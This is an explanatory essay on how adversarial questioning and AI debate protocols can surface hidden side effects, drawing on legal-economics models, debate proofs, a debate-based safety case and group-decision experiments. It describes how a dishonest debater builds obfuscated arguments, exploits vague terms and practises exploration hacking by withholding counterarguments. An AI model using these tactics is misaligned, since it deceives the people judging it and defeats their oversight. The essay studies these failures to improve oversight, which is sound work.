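The 180 is the number of safe plans among candid proposers minus the number of unsafe ones, 240 − 60. Failing a candid proposer is usually a mistake, and candid proposers far outnumber withholders, so questioning helps only if β is more than 4.5 times α. The critic chose a test with a ratio of exactly 4.5. Even flawless questioning would leave 60 errors, because in those cases nobody is hiding anything and the trial itself was wrong.

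A better-informed critic has to meet a higher standard, because its failure to produce a study counts in the proposer's favor. If the critic had a 50% chance of finding the laboratory study itself, it would already have revealed half of the 40 hidden studies. The ratio would then have to exceed 9, and a single discrepancy would no longer persuade the judge.

In the main version of the model, the critic tries to discredit the proposer even when it knows that the proposer hid nothing. A referee pointed out that this would be unethical and possibly illegal, so Fluet and Lanzi also consider an honest critic, who asks questions only when it doesn't know whether the proposer is hiding something. This doesn't change how the procedures compare. When an honest critic asks no questions, the judge also learns that the proposer has been candid.

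### Why both sides search less

So far the example has assumed that the parties' searches stay the same. But hostile questioning makes the proposer less likely to win with whatever it finds, so a proposer who expects it has less reason to search. The critic also searches less, because it can hope to win by questioning the proposer instead of finding its own evidence.

Fluet and Lanzi calculate the effect when the first piece of evidence is 70% accurate and a second piece exists half the time. They compare two kinds of questioning that are equally good overall at distinguishing parties who withhold evidence from those who don't. With the first kind, some answers nearly prove that the proposer is hiding something. With the second, some answers nearly prove that the proposer is hiding nothing, but no answer raises the odds of concealment more than fivefold.

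| Procedure | Proposer finds the evidence | Critic finds the evidence | Candid proposers who fail | Withholders who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| First kind, cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| First kind, with redirect | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |
| Second kind, cross-examination only | 76.3% | 13.3% | 64.6% | 99.4% | 71.7% |
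| Second kind, with redirect | 82.7% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

For comparison, a judge who saw all the evidence directly would be right 85% of the time, and one who saw none would be right half the time.

Fluet and Lanzi prove that, under their assumptions, cross-examination alone always makes decisions worse than no questioning at all. In the first case, accuracy falls by about three percentage points. By their formula, roughly two-fifths of that loss comes from the critic's weaker search and the rest from the proposer's weaker search.

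Redirect partly restores the proposer's incentive to search, because fewer candid proposers fail than under cross-examination alone. It also makes the critic less able to rely on making the proposer look bad. But the proposer still searches less than it would without any questioning. In the first case, the judge's better use of the evidence outweighs this and accuracy ends up slightly higher than without questioning, while in the second it ends up slightly lower. These differences are small and depend on how burdensome searching is assumed to be, so their direction matters more than their size.

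Questioning also saves money, since both parties typically spend less on their searches. A judge who cares about the cost of the procedure might accept slightly worse decisions in return for the savings.

Fluet and Lanzi compare this loss of effort with the effect of mandatory disclosure. The risk of being caught withholding evidence works like a rule that sometimes forces disclosure. It discourages searching, as in Xu and Suen's model, but gives the judge more information. The risk of failing cross-examination despite being candid also discourages searching, and makes the judge's information worse.

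Like penalties for concealment, hostile questioning makes proposers less likely to withhold side effects they know about, but it may leave more side effects unforeseen. With hostile questioning, both the critic and the proposer search less for them.

### Questioning an AI proposer

Fluet and Lanzi do not discuss AI, so the rules below are an inference from their model.

An AI proposer, or a system acting for it, should be able to respond after the critic finishes and before the judge decides. If a critic points out that a reservoir plan gives two different water volumes, the proposer may explain that one is for the dry season. If nobody can speak for the proposer, the judge should ask the obvious follow-up questions. The critic should not decide what counts as a failure, because it benefits from a standard that many candid proposers would fail.

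The judge also needs to know how often candid proposers show a discrepancy. Suppose the rate in the reservoir example were 40%, but the judge still believed it was 20% and rejected every plan with a discrepancy. The number of errors would rise from 100 to 136. Courts have no good way to measure this rate. An AI developer could estimate it by asking a system the same questions about thousands of test plans, some with a side effect the system had been told to hide.

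Searching for side effects needs its own reward. If an AI proposer loses reward whenever a mixed finding exposes it to hostile questions, it may learn to look for fewer side effects. Required tests and rewards for documented side effects would help here too. The critic needs the same tests and rewards, because it might otherwise learn to unsettle the proposer instead of studying the reservoir.

Two features of the model may not carry over to AI systems. Its proposers always answer truthfully, whereas an AI system might lie, and a consistent lie could pass any test based on discrepancies. Also, a judge in the model who detects hidden evidence knows what it would have shown, whereas a judge who catches an AI system hiding something about a reservoir would still have to find out whether it was the toxin, the copper or something else.

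### Should the judge ask the questions?

In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination followed by redirect gives the judge the same information as questioning the witness directly, provided the judge can ask the same questions. The case for letting opponents ask the questions therefore depends on whether they know better than the judge what to ask, or will work harder to find out.

Some procedures are a compromise between cross-examination and judge-led questioning. American colleges have argued for years over whether students accused of sexual assault should be able to have their accusers cross-examined. Opponents feared this would discourage people from reporting assaults, while supporters appealed to the rights of the accused. One proposal was for the accused to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the most useful ones. An AI critic could likewise draft questions for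 a human judge to choose from, which would help if the judge knows too little to write them.

The effort problem is more serious. Economists compare an adversarial procedure, in which the parties find and present the evidence, with an inquisitorial one, in which the judge investigates. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) finds that advocates search harder than a judge would, and that the judge also learns something from their silence. But advocates also hide evidence, and if this concealment is severe enough, the judge does better to investigate.

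An example based on *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) shows why a party will pay for advice that a judge would not. Suppose the judge thinks a plan is 60% likely to be unsafe and will reject it without new evidence. An expert reaches an opinion 80% of the time, and that opinion is right 70% of the time. Consulting the expert raises the judge's chance of a correct decision from 60% to 68%. If the proposer hires the same expert and the critic hires nobody, the proposer's chance of approval rises from zero to about 37%. If the expert's fee is a tenth of what each has at stake, the proposer would hire the expert and the judge would not.

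Kim also finds that the judge decides more accurately with neutral experts than with the same amount of advice from experts the parties choose. Under American rules, a party can informally consult a dozen experts, retain five, and present only the most favorable.

Paying the judge to investigate has its own problems. *The Inquisitor Judge's Trilemma* (Nakao and Tsumagari, 2012) finds that a judge in a criminal trial may have three tasks, and that an incentive to do one better can make the judge worse at another.

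#### Shin's case for the parties

Advocates' harder work is not the only advantage of an adversarial procedure. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) finds that the adversarial procedure is strictly better than an inquiry by the arbitrator alone, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof where it is most useful.

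In an example much simpler than Shin's model, a plan is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The proposer has proof of the truth 80% of the time and the critic 40% of the time, and each shows it only if it helps their own case. An investigating judge would have proof 60% of the time, the average of the two, and would otherwise have to guess, so the judge would be wrong 20% of the time.

Under the adversarial procedure, the hard cases are those in which both parties are silent. Of 1,000 plans, this happens with 100 safe ones that the proposer can't prove safe and 300 unsafe ones that the critic can't prove unsafe. The judge rejects all 400 and is wrong about only the 100 safe ones, or 10% of all plans. The proposer can usually prove that a safe plan is safe, so the proposer's silence is strong evidence against the plan, whereas a judge who investigates and finds nothing has learned nothing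 about whether the plan is safe.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1997), an earlier version of the article, attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that the better informed a party already is, the more the judge gains from improving its information further. The example has an extreme form of this property, since only the better-informed party's knowledge affects the error rate. If both parties had proof 60% of the time, the two procedures would be equally good. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) later tested Shin's prediction about cases in which no decisive fact comes out.

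#### Why other models disagree

In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) conclude that neither regime dominates. The parties know more than the judge, but an ideal investigating judge is neutral. In their model, the adversarial judge forms an estimate from the most favorable evidence each party produces, while the investigating judge averages a sample.

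Suppose the true level of toxin is 10 and any single test is equally likely to give any reading from 0 to 20. If each party runs nine tests, the proposer's lowest reading will be 2 on average and the critic's highest will be 18. Halfway between them is 10, the true level, and this estimate is typically slightly closer to the truth than the average of all 18 readings. If test errors instead follow a bell curve, the average is much more accurate. If the proposer can afford 19 tests while the critic can afford only four, the proposer's lowest reading will be 1 on average and the critic's highest will be 16, which gives an estimate of 8.5.

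The main difference from Shin seems to be how the judge treats one-sided evidence. Shin's arbitrator considers how well informed each party is likely to be, while the judge in Kobayashi and Froeb's model applies a fixed rule to the two most extreme results. A judge who knew that the proposer had run 19 tests and the critic four could correct the estimate of 8.5, and much of the case for neutral testing would disappear. The adversarial procedure therefore needs a judge who knows roughly how much each side has searched. For an AI proposer, a complete log of its tests and searches might give the judge this information.

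The cost of gathering evidence can sometimes keep a judge from being misled by selective evidence. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes an earlier model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which a naive jury treats the evidence as a random sample, although each party shows only what helps it. Suppose 30% of tests favor the plan. The proposer needs about 3.3 tests to get one favorable result, while the critic needs about 1.4 to get an unfavorable one. If a test costs both parties the same, each stops when another useful result isn't worth the cost, and the jury sees favorable and unfavorable results in the true ratio of 30 to 70. This also corrects some forms of jury bias, but Farmer and Pecorino showed in 2000 that it does not correct others, and that the parties' evidence can even make the bias worse.

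The result also depends on equal costs. If the proposer pays half as much per test as the critic, about 46% of the results the jury sees will favor the plan, compared with 30% when costs are equal. *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) finds that the adversarial system produces better settlements when the parties are evenly matched. Once one party has more than a moderate advantage in costs or resources, the inquisitorial system does better, because the judge can limit the bias in that party's evidence. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigation.

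Two sides with the same facts can still disagree about what the facts mean. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court in which each party proposes an interpretation of shared evidence and the court picks the one that seems more likely. If the court never errs, both parties propose the most likely interpretation, and a neutral expert would add nothing. If the court does err, each party slants its interpretation in its own favor, because a less likely one sometimes wins. With moderate error, for example, an interpretation half as likely as its rival still wins a third of the time.

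The resulting decisions tend to favor the party with the more extreme and less likely account. This bias shrinks as the court gets better at judging or has more evidence. A judge who cannot evaluate a toxicology report may therefore do better to ask a neutral toxicologist what it means, even if a critic found the report.

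## What proofs about AI debate guarantee about omissions

Computer scientists have tried to prove how much a judge can learn from a debate between AI systems that know far more than the judge. Their proofs assume that each debater tries to win. For omissions, the debaters argue over the claim that a plan has no serious side effect.

That claim is much easier to refute than to prove, because one side effect that the judge can check refutes it, while a proof must rule out every possible side effect. Suppose copper sulfate might react with any of 30 substances in a reservoir, and harm could come from any one, two or three of them together. That makes 4,525 cases, and allowing combinations of any size raises the number above a billion. A general argument can rule out many cases at once, but the arguments together must cover every case.

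### A plan that survives every objection

Irving and colleagues relate the length of a debate to complexity classes, which group problems by how much computation they require. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, q. In the table, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀y means "for every y".

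| Statements in the debate | What H can settle | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Questions that H can answer alone | H(q) | P |
| One | Whether some plan passes a check that H can run | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | Whether some plan survives every objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with q | Whether some plan survives every objection, given the best replies on both sides | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … | PSPACE |

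In a debate with two statements, the proposer names a plan, the critic names an objection, and the judge, H, decides whether the plan survives it. The proposer can be sure of winning only with a plan that has no good objection. The critic searches for objections and H runs once, so H benefits from a search it could never carry out itself.

Longer debates can settle the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a proposer might state how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a million. The proposer also states how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic says which. They repeat this with the disputed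 half, and after about 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, which the judge tests.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so the critic names any serious side effect that H can recognize. The critic's silence therefore proves that the plan has no such side effect. Real critics miss things, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often. Irving and colleagues call the comparison between the theorem and real debates only an analogy. Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiments.

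### Questioning copies of a debater

At OpenAI in 2019, people debated physics problems in front of judges who found them confusing. The dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by being vague. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, give the example of an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. A debater claims that the water spills over when the air escapes, because "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and the air together displace no more than before. The debater could switch between these two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on the objection.

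The researchers' remedy was a form of cross-examination in which the critic questions a copy of the proposer, saved when the proposer made the statement being questioned. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit what came later. The critic can also put the same question to several copies, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge any inconsistency.

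Suppose a proposer writes that the copper dose suits "the volume of the dam", without saying whether this means the volume when full or this month. A copy has to choose one. If it answers "when full", the critic can show that the dam is low, and if it answers "this month", the critic can show that the dose is too high for so little water.

In theory, questioning copies of a debater raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so the critic would already know of any side effect the proposer was withholding. But no copy can reveal a side effect that the proposer never foresaw. Barnes and colleagues let the judge treat as true any claim that both debaters accept, so if both believe that the algae are harmless, the judge will too.

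### Checking one step of a long argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a protocol that spares the judge almost all the reading:

1. The proposer writes out every step of its reasoning.
2. The critic names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and ignores the rest.

The proposer can submit a plan in this way, together with a step-by-step justification. The judge can check the justification with a fixed number of human judgments, however long it is, but that number can be large. Because human raters disagree, the proposer may have to predict what share of them would accept a step, and the judge then has to poll them. With the constants in the paper's proof, this would take about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even in a favorable case, though a practical version could presumably use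 far fewer.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read when every step has a definite answer. For a computation with about a million steps, 23 bits are enough: 20 to identify the step the critic named, one for that step's result and two for its inputs. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. More generally, if a debate of polynomial length can decide a question, the judge can decide it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

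An invented reservoir plan shows what this kind of checking catches. Suppose the proposer writes:

1. The dam holds 300 million liters.
2. Adding 300 kilograms of copper sulfate gives one milligram per liter.
3. That concentration kills the bloom.
4. It also keeps copper below the limit for drinking water.
5. The treatment is therefore safe.

If the dam is nearly empty, step 1 is false. A critic who knows this names the step, the judge looks up the water level, and the plan fails. But no step mentions the toxin, and the first four steps can all be true. The critic could attack step 5, but in the 2026 model everyone knows in advance which computation they are checking, so if the rules define a plan as safe when the copper stays below the limit, step 5 follows.

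The judge could require the proposer to add a step such as "Nothing else in the treated water will make people ill," which would turn the omission into a false statement that a critic can name. But this step is much harder to check than a water level. A critic would have to give the toxin as a counterexample, which requires knowing about it. The 2023 theorems also cover only reasoning that a person could verify by reading it in full.

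### Flaws that nobody can locate

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument with every step written out for a person to check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short. The debaters then have to split the claim into parts and argue about one of them, as in the prime-counting example. This works only if the critic can tell which part is wrong.

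Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it. For example, a fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can say that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the critic can say which only by finding a factor, which may be infeasible.

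A debater can build an obfuscated argument with a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then argues for "A" and for "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, but the critic can't say which without knowing whether A is true. Splitting both in the same way gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. An honest argument of the same length would look much the same to this judge. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

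A critic can be confident that a plan has a harmful side effect without being able to find the false step in the proposer's argument. Suppose it has learned from many past cases that people tend to fall ill after water treatments like the one proposed, but it doesn't know why. The proposer lists 200 compounds in the water and claims that each is harmless. The critic is sure that one of them is harmful, but can say only that each has a 0.5% chance of being the one. If it has to name a false step, it will almost certainly lose. It would have a good argument if it could show the judge records of the past cases, but the problem remains when its confidence comes from patterns that it can't explain to the judge.

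If a system recommends a plan because of its expected consequences, Barnes and Christiano want it to tell people what those consequences are. They now doubt that debate can achieve this in every case where a sound argument exists, regardless of the argument's length. If debaters can't reliably find flaws, the judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it contained many of them.

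### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a revision of a 2025 paper, no longer require the critic to locate the flaw. In simplified form, their protocol works like this:

1. The proposer, or "prover", splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The critic, or "estimator", gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
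3. The proposer picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

The proposer gains in proportion to the critic's error if it has the direction right, and loses in proportion if it doesn't.

In the example with 200 compounds, the critic can reject the plan by saying that exactly one compound is harmful, while giving each a 99.5% chance of being harmless. If the proposer picks a compound at random and says that 99.5% is too low, it gains 0.005 in 199 cases out of 200 and loses 0.995 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. A proposer that knew which compound was harmful could gain by pointing to it, but that would expose the side effect.

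Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the critic can always find estimates in which the proposer can detect no significant error on average, without using much more computation than the proposer. But a critic could give the same estimates when all 200 compounds are harmless, so an honest proposer needs an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in its subclaims. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong.

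The paper's example is a drug that was effective in two-thirds of studies. Overturning a quarter of those favorable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The table compares this example with two arguments about the reservoir, assuming each part has a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

| Argument | ρ | Largest chance that the conclusion changes |
|---|---|---|
| Most of three safety tests were favorable, and in fact all three were | 1.5 | 0.75% |
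| Most studies were favorable, and in fact two-thirds were | 4 | 2% |
| All 200 compounds are harmless | 200 | 100% |

The natural way to argue that a plan has no serious side effect is to list the hazards and rule out each one, but such an argument is about as unstable as an argument can be. The proposer also couldn't present 200 subclaims at once, because the critic's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. Repeatedly splitting the list in half reduces ρ to 2 for each split. But after eight rounds, an honest proposer is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/512. By the paper's bound, keeping dishonest proposers below that takes the critic more work than checking all 200 compounds one by one.

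The protocol works better with overlapping evidence. For example, the proposer could have several laboratories give samples of the treated water to mice. This would test for many toxins at once, including some that nobody had listed. Researchers used mouse tests to find that the Palm Island strain was dangerous.

An honest proposer needs stability to win, but the critic doesn't need it to defeat a false argument. When the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the plan even if it is safe. (The main theorem of the original preprint handled stability incorrectly, and the 2026 version corrects the error.) The guarantee still depends on the human judgments in the last round. If people wrongly believe a compound is harmless, the protocol's verdict will repeat their error.

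### When the debate ends too soon

The debates discussed so far have been long enough for the disputed point to come out. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study debates that may be too short for that. In their "feature debates", the world is a list of facts, both debaters know all of them, and each statement reveals one. The judge updates correctly on each fact but doesn't consider why a debater chose it. The debate reaches the truth if the answer depends on no more facts than each side can reveal, but the error can be as large as possible if it depends on one more.

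Suppose the copper treatment is dangerous only if three things are true: the algae contain a toxin, the copper bursts their cells, and the treatment plant cannot remove dissolved toxin. The judge gives each a 20% chance, independently, and so starts with a 0.8% estimate that the treatment is dangerous. Revealing that one of them is true raises the estimate to 4%, revealing two raises it to 20%, and revealing all three raises it to 100%. If the critic can make only two statements, the judge will still think the plan is probably safe.

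The proposer can also make the critic use up statements on distractions. Suppose the critic has three statements, but the proposer reveals that the plant recently installed a carbon filter that would remove the toxin. The critic knows that the filter is out of order and has to use one statement to say so. That leaves two statements for three facts, and the judge again ends at 20%. Kovařík and Carey show that a single distraction can take several statements to answer.

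Short debates can also lead a judge to reject a safe plan. If a plan is safe only when six conditions hold, each with a 50% chance, and the proposer has time to show that three hold, the judge will think the plan only 12.5% likely to be safe, as long as the critic doesn't mention the other three. A more skeptical judge would do better, since a critic who knew of a failed condition would have named it.

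Two checks can suggest how much a debate has left out. The simpler one is to change who speaks last. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth.

The other check applies when the facts are independent pieces of evidence and the debaters present their strongest ones first. Suppose 20 facts are relevant, each side has revealed five, and the last facts shown each changed the odds by a factor of at most 1.1. Together, the remaining ten can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.6. A judge who is 90% confident that the plan is safe would still be at least about 78% confident after hearing them all. This calculation covers only facts that the debaters know.

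A debate can also reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a selective picture. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a correct verdict does not determine which true claims the debaters present, in what order, or how they frame them.

### What a developer would still have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what an AI developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company, in a data center with no outside connection. The paper concludes that the safety case is not strong with current techniques.

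The case needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues hope that prover-estimator debate will do this, so the arguments must also be stable for the system to be useful.

It also needs good human judgments. Random mistakes should average out during training, but mistakes that most judges share, such as the belief that *Cylindrospermopsis* was harmless, will not.

Debate is meant to keep errors rare, not to eliminate them, so it must be used only where a few errors cannot do serious harm. If 1% of approved plans have a serious hidden side effect, a developer who carries out 100 approved plans should expect about one to go wrong. That may be tolerable for research papers that other people will check, but not for plans that affect a town's drinking water.

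The judge's question also matters. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating whether a research paper contains untrue claims, but warn that this might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading. For a plan, it would be better to debate whether its description omits a serious side effect.

The largest gap concerns exploration, which means trying different strategies during training. Training can reward a critic for raising an objection only if the critic sometimes raises it, so a critic that never asks about toxins will not learn that such questions win debates. This can happen by accident, if training settles on objections that work fairly well and stops improving. It can also happen through exploration hacking, in which a system avoids a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For instance, a debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it.

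Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for this. One is to stop training the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was already playing as well as it could. But a critic that avoided an objection earlier could keep avoiding it, and the test would then miss the problem. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get reliable guarantees of exploration, and strongly expect to need new methods for examining the inside of a model.

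## Experiments and cases with people

The models and proofs assume that the parties play well and that the judge knows what to infer when a party stays silent. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions, because the experimenter knows every hidden fact and can count how many the parties reveal.

### Who should ask about a hidden fact

In the late 1990s, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and their colleagues staged disputes over money in which the decisive facts might not come out. The work began with *Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Legal Procedure* (Dusek, Vyborna and colleagues, 1997). *Fact-Finding in the Legal Procedure* (Block, Parker and Dusek, 1998) then compared inquiries led by the parties with those led by the judge.

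Judge-led inquiry revealed more than party-led inquiry when only one side knew a fact, but less when the opponent had related information.

A likely reason is that a questioner needs somewhere to start. Suppose only the contractor knows that the estimate of the reservoir's volume is out of date. An opponent with no hint of this knows no better than the judge what to ask, and may use the time on points that help their own case. But an opponent who has seen the rainfall figures can ask why the estimate hasn't changed after a dry year, and will press harder than a judge would because they stand to win.

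Milgrom and Roberts's disclosure theory assumes that rivals know the same facts, but in these experiments the opponent needed only related information for party-led inquiry to do better than judge-led inquiry. A critic of the reservoir plan may not need the proposer's toxin report if it has the list of algae found in the water.

Block and Parker found that when facts stayed hidden, decision makers in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to divide the money equally. The decision makers did not reason like the arbitrator in Shin's theory, who holds silence against whichever side should have been able to prove its case.

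This could cancel the advantage that Shin found. In the earlier example, a judge who rejected all 400 plans on which both parties were silent was wrong 100 times. A judge who approved half of them at random would be wrong 200 times, as often as the judge who investigated alone. An equal split is at least a compromise when the dispute is over money, but a town must either approve or reject a treatment for its reservoir.

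### Rivals who can speak only for themselves

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, measured how much more people disclose when they have a rival. The 173 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 30 rounds in a laboratory at the University of Nottingham:

1. A sender draws a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely.
2. The sender shows the number to a receiver or stays silent. Lying is impossible.
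3. The receiver reports what they think the number is. Receivers earn more for accuracy, and senders earn more when the report is higher.

In some sessions each receiver faced two senders, who each drew their own number. The receiver also named a preferred sender, who had a 75% chance of being the only one to earn anything that round, while the other had a 25% chance. In theory, unraveling leads every sender who drew a 2 or more to disclose, with or without a rival.

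| Number drawn | Disclosed, one sender | Disclosed, two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition mainly led senders to disclose middling numbers. By Sheth's payoff formula, a lone sender earns about 17 points by showing a 2 and about 29 by staying silent and getting the average guess of 2.29. With two senders, most of the gain from hiding a 2 disappeared, because receivers who saw one number and one blank preferred, about 97% of the time, the sender who had disclosed. Against a silent rival, showing a 2 earned about 12 points on average and hiding it about 13.

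The receivers did not become more skeptical of silence with competition. The numbers that senders hid averaged 1.85 without competition and 1.62 with it. Receivers' guesses averaged 2.29 and 2.23, and the difference between those two averages was not statistically significant. Their beliefs explain part of the error. They judged correctly how often senders disclose low numbers, but underestimated how often senders disclose middling and high ones, so they expected hidden numbers to be higher than they were. Their guesses were also higher than their stated beliefs implied. They got no feedback between rounds, but their guesses still fell by about half a point over the 30 rounds.

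Receivers still earned more with two senders because they saw more of the numbers. But Sheth cites a 2017 auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which competition also increased disclosure, yet buyers didn't allow for the sellers' selectivity and ended up no better off.

The worst news stayed hidden in both versions, because a sender with a 1 had no reason to show it and a rival could disclose only its own number. But a critic can talk about the proposer's plan, so Sheth's experiment is better evidence about two firms bidding for a contract than about a firm and its critic.

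Even for bidders the result may be too favorable, because Sheth paid the receivers only for accuracy. They did better with a disclosed 2 than with a blank, because they could report the 2 correctly. When both senders disclosed, most receivers chose the higher number, but their pay didn't depend on that choice. A town has to live with the plan it picks, so it needs a high number. If it took silence to mean 2.2, as these receivers did, it would choose a silent bidder over one who disclosed a 2.

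### Facts scattered across a group

Sheth's senders knew exactly what they were hiding. In an organization, each person may know a different drawback of the plan without anyone hiding anything.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, studied 28 groups of three students in Munich. Each group made four decisions, such as which apartment to rent or which applicant to hire, and chose among three options each time. Each member saw only nine of the 15 facts about each option. In the first three decisions, the researchers distributed the facts so that the worst option looked best to each member.

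| Option | All the facts | What each member saw |
|---|---|---|
| The best | 9 good, 3 neutral, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 neutral, 3 bad |
| The worst | 6 good, 3 neutral, 6 bad | 6 good, 1 neutral, 2 bad |

All three members knew every good point of the worst option, but only one member knew each of its six bad points.

Half the groups discussed the options freely. In the others, each member had to argue for one option and against the other two, whatever they really thought. Members swapped options every three minutes. Without the swaps, a member who had to argue for an option and was the only one who knew of a flaw in it would never have mentioned the flaw.

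Groups that used advocacy mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in free discussion. The gap was widest in the last two decisions, when the advocates had had some practice. But these groups also mentioned more of the facts that everyone knew, 76% compared with 69%.

Much of this bias towards shared facts follows from simple probability. If each member of a three-person group has a 38% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 38% of the time, and a fact known to all three comes up 76% of the time. A side effect that only one person has noticed is therefore less likely to come up than one everyone has noticed, even when that person has every reason to mention it.

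The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. In the three misleading tasks, groups chose the best option only 7% of the time, far less often than if they had picked at random. When most members started with the same preference, the group nearly always chose it, and the share of unshared facts that members discussed did not predict how good the decision was. No group chose the best option unless at least one member had favored it from the start. The experiment was small and had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of advocacy on decisions, but there is little sign that it missed a large one.

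These groups did not meet the last of the four conditions, because the people deciding gave too little weight to the facts that came out. They had also formed a preference before the discussion began. A judge who hears the proposer and the critic before forming a view might do better.

#### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that many studies have found that groups make better decisions with a devil's advocate or a similar technique. But in those studies every member received the same information, so the technique may have helped people make better use of what they already knew rather than tell each other something new.

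Sincere disagreement has worked better when the relevant facts are spread among group members. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues in which groups that disagreed more beforehand shared more information and were more likely to find the best option. In a later experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that prior disagreement helped even when no member initially favored the best option.

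This comparison is only suggestive because it is between separate experiments, but the Munich results point to a possible explanation. In 64 of the 84 misleading cases, all three members preferred the worst option before they met. A member who argues for three minutes against an option they like still likes it when the group decides, whereas a sincere dissenter has to be persuaded or outvoted.

### A reviewer with inside access

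Outside the laboratory, what a critic can find depends on what the proposer lets it see. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, gave non-public material to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to use in reviewing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low. Anthropic was in effect the proposer, METR the critic and the public one of the judges. The omissions were mostly evidence about risks rather than side effects, but they left the public in the same position as a judge who isn't told about a plan's side effects.

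Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's own research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording matched the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

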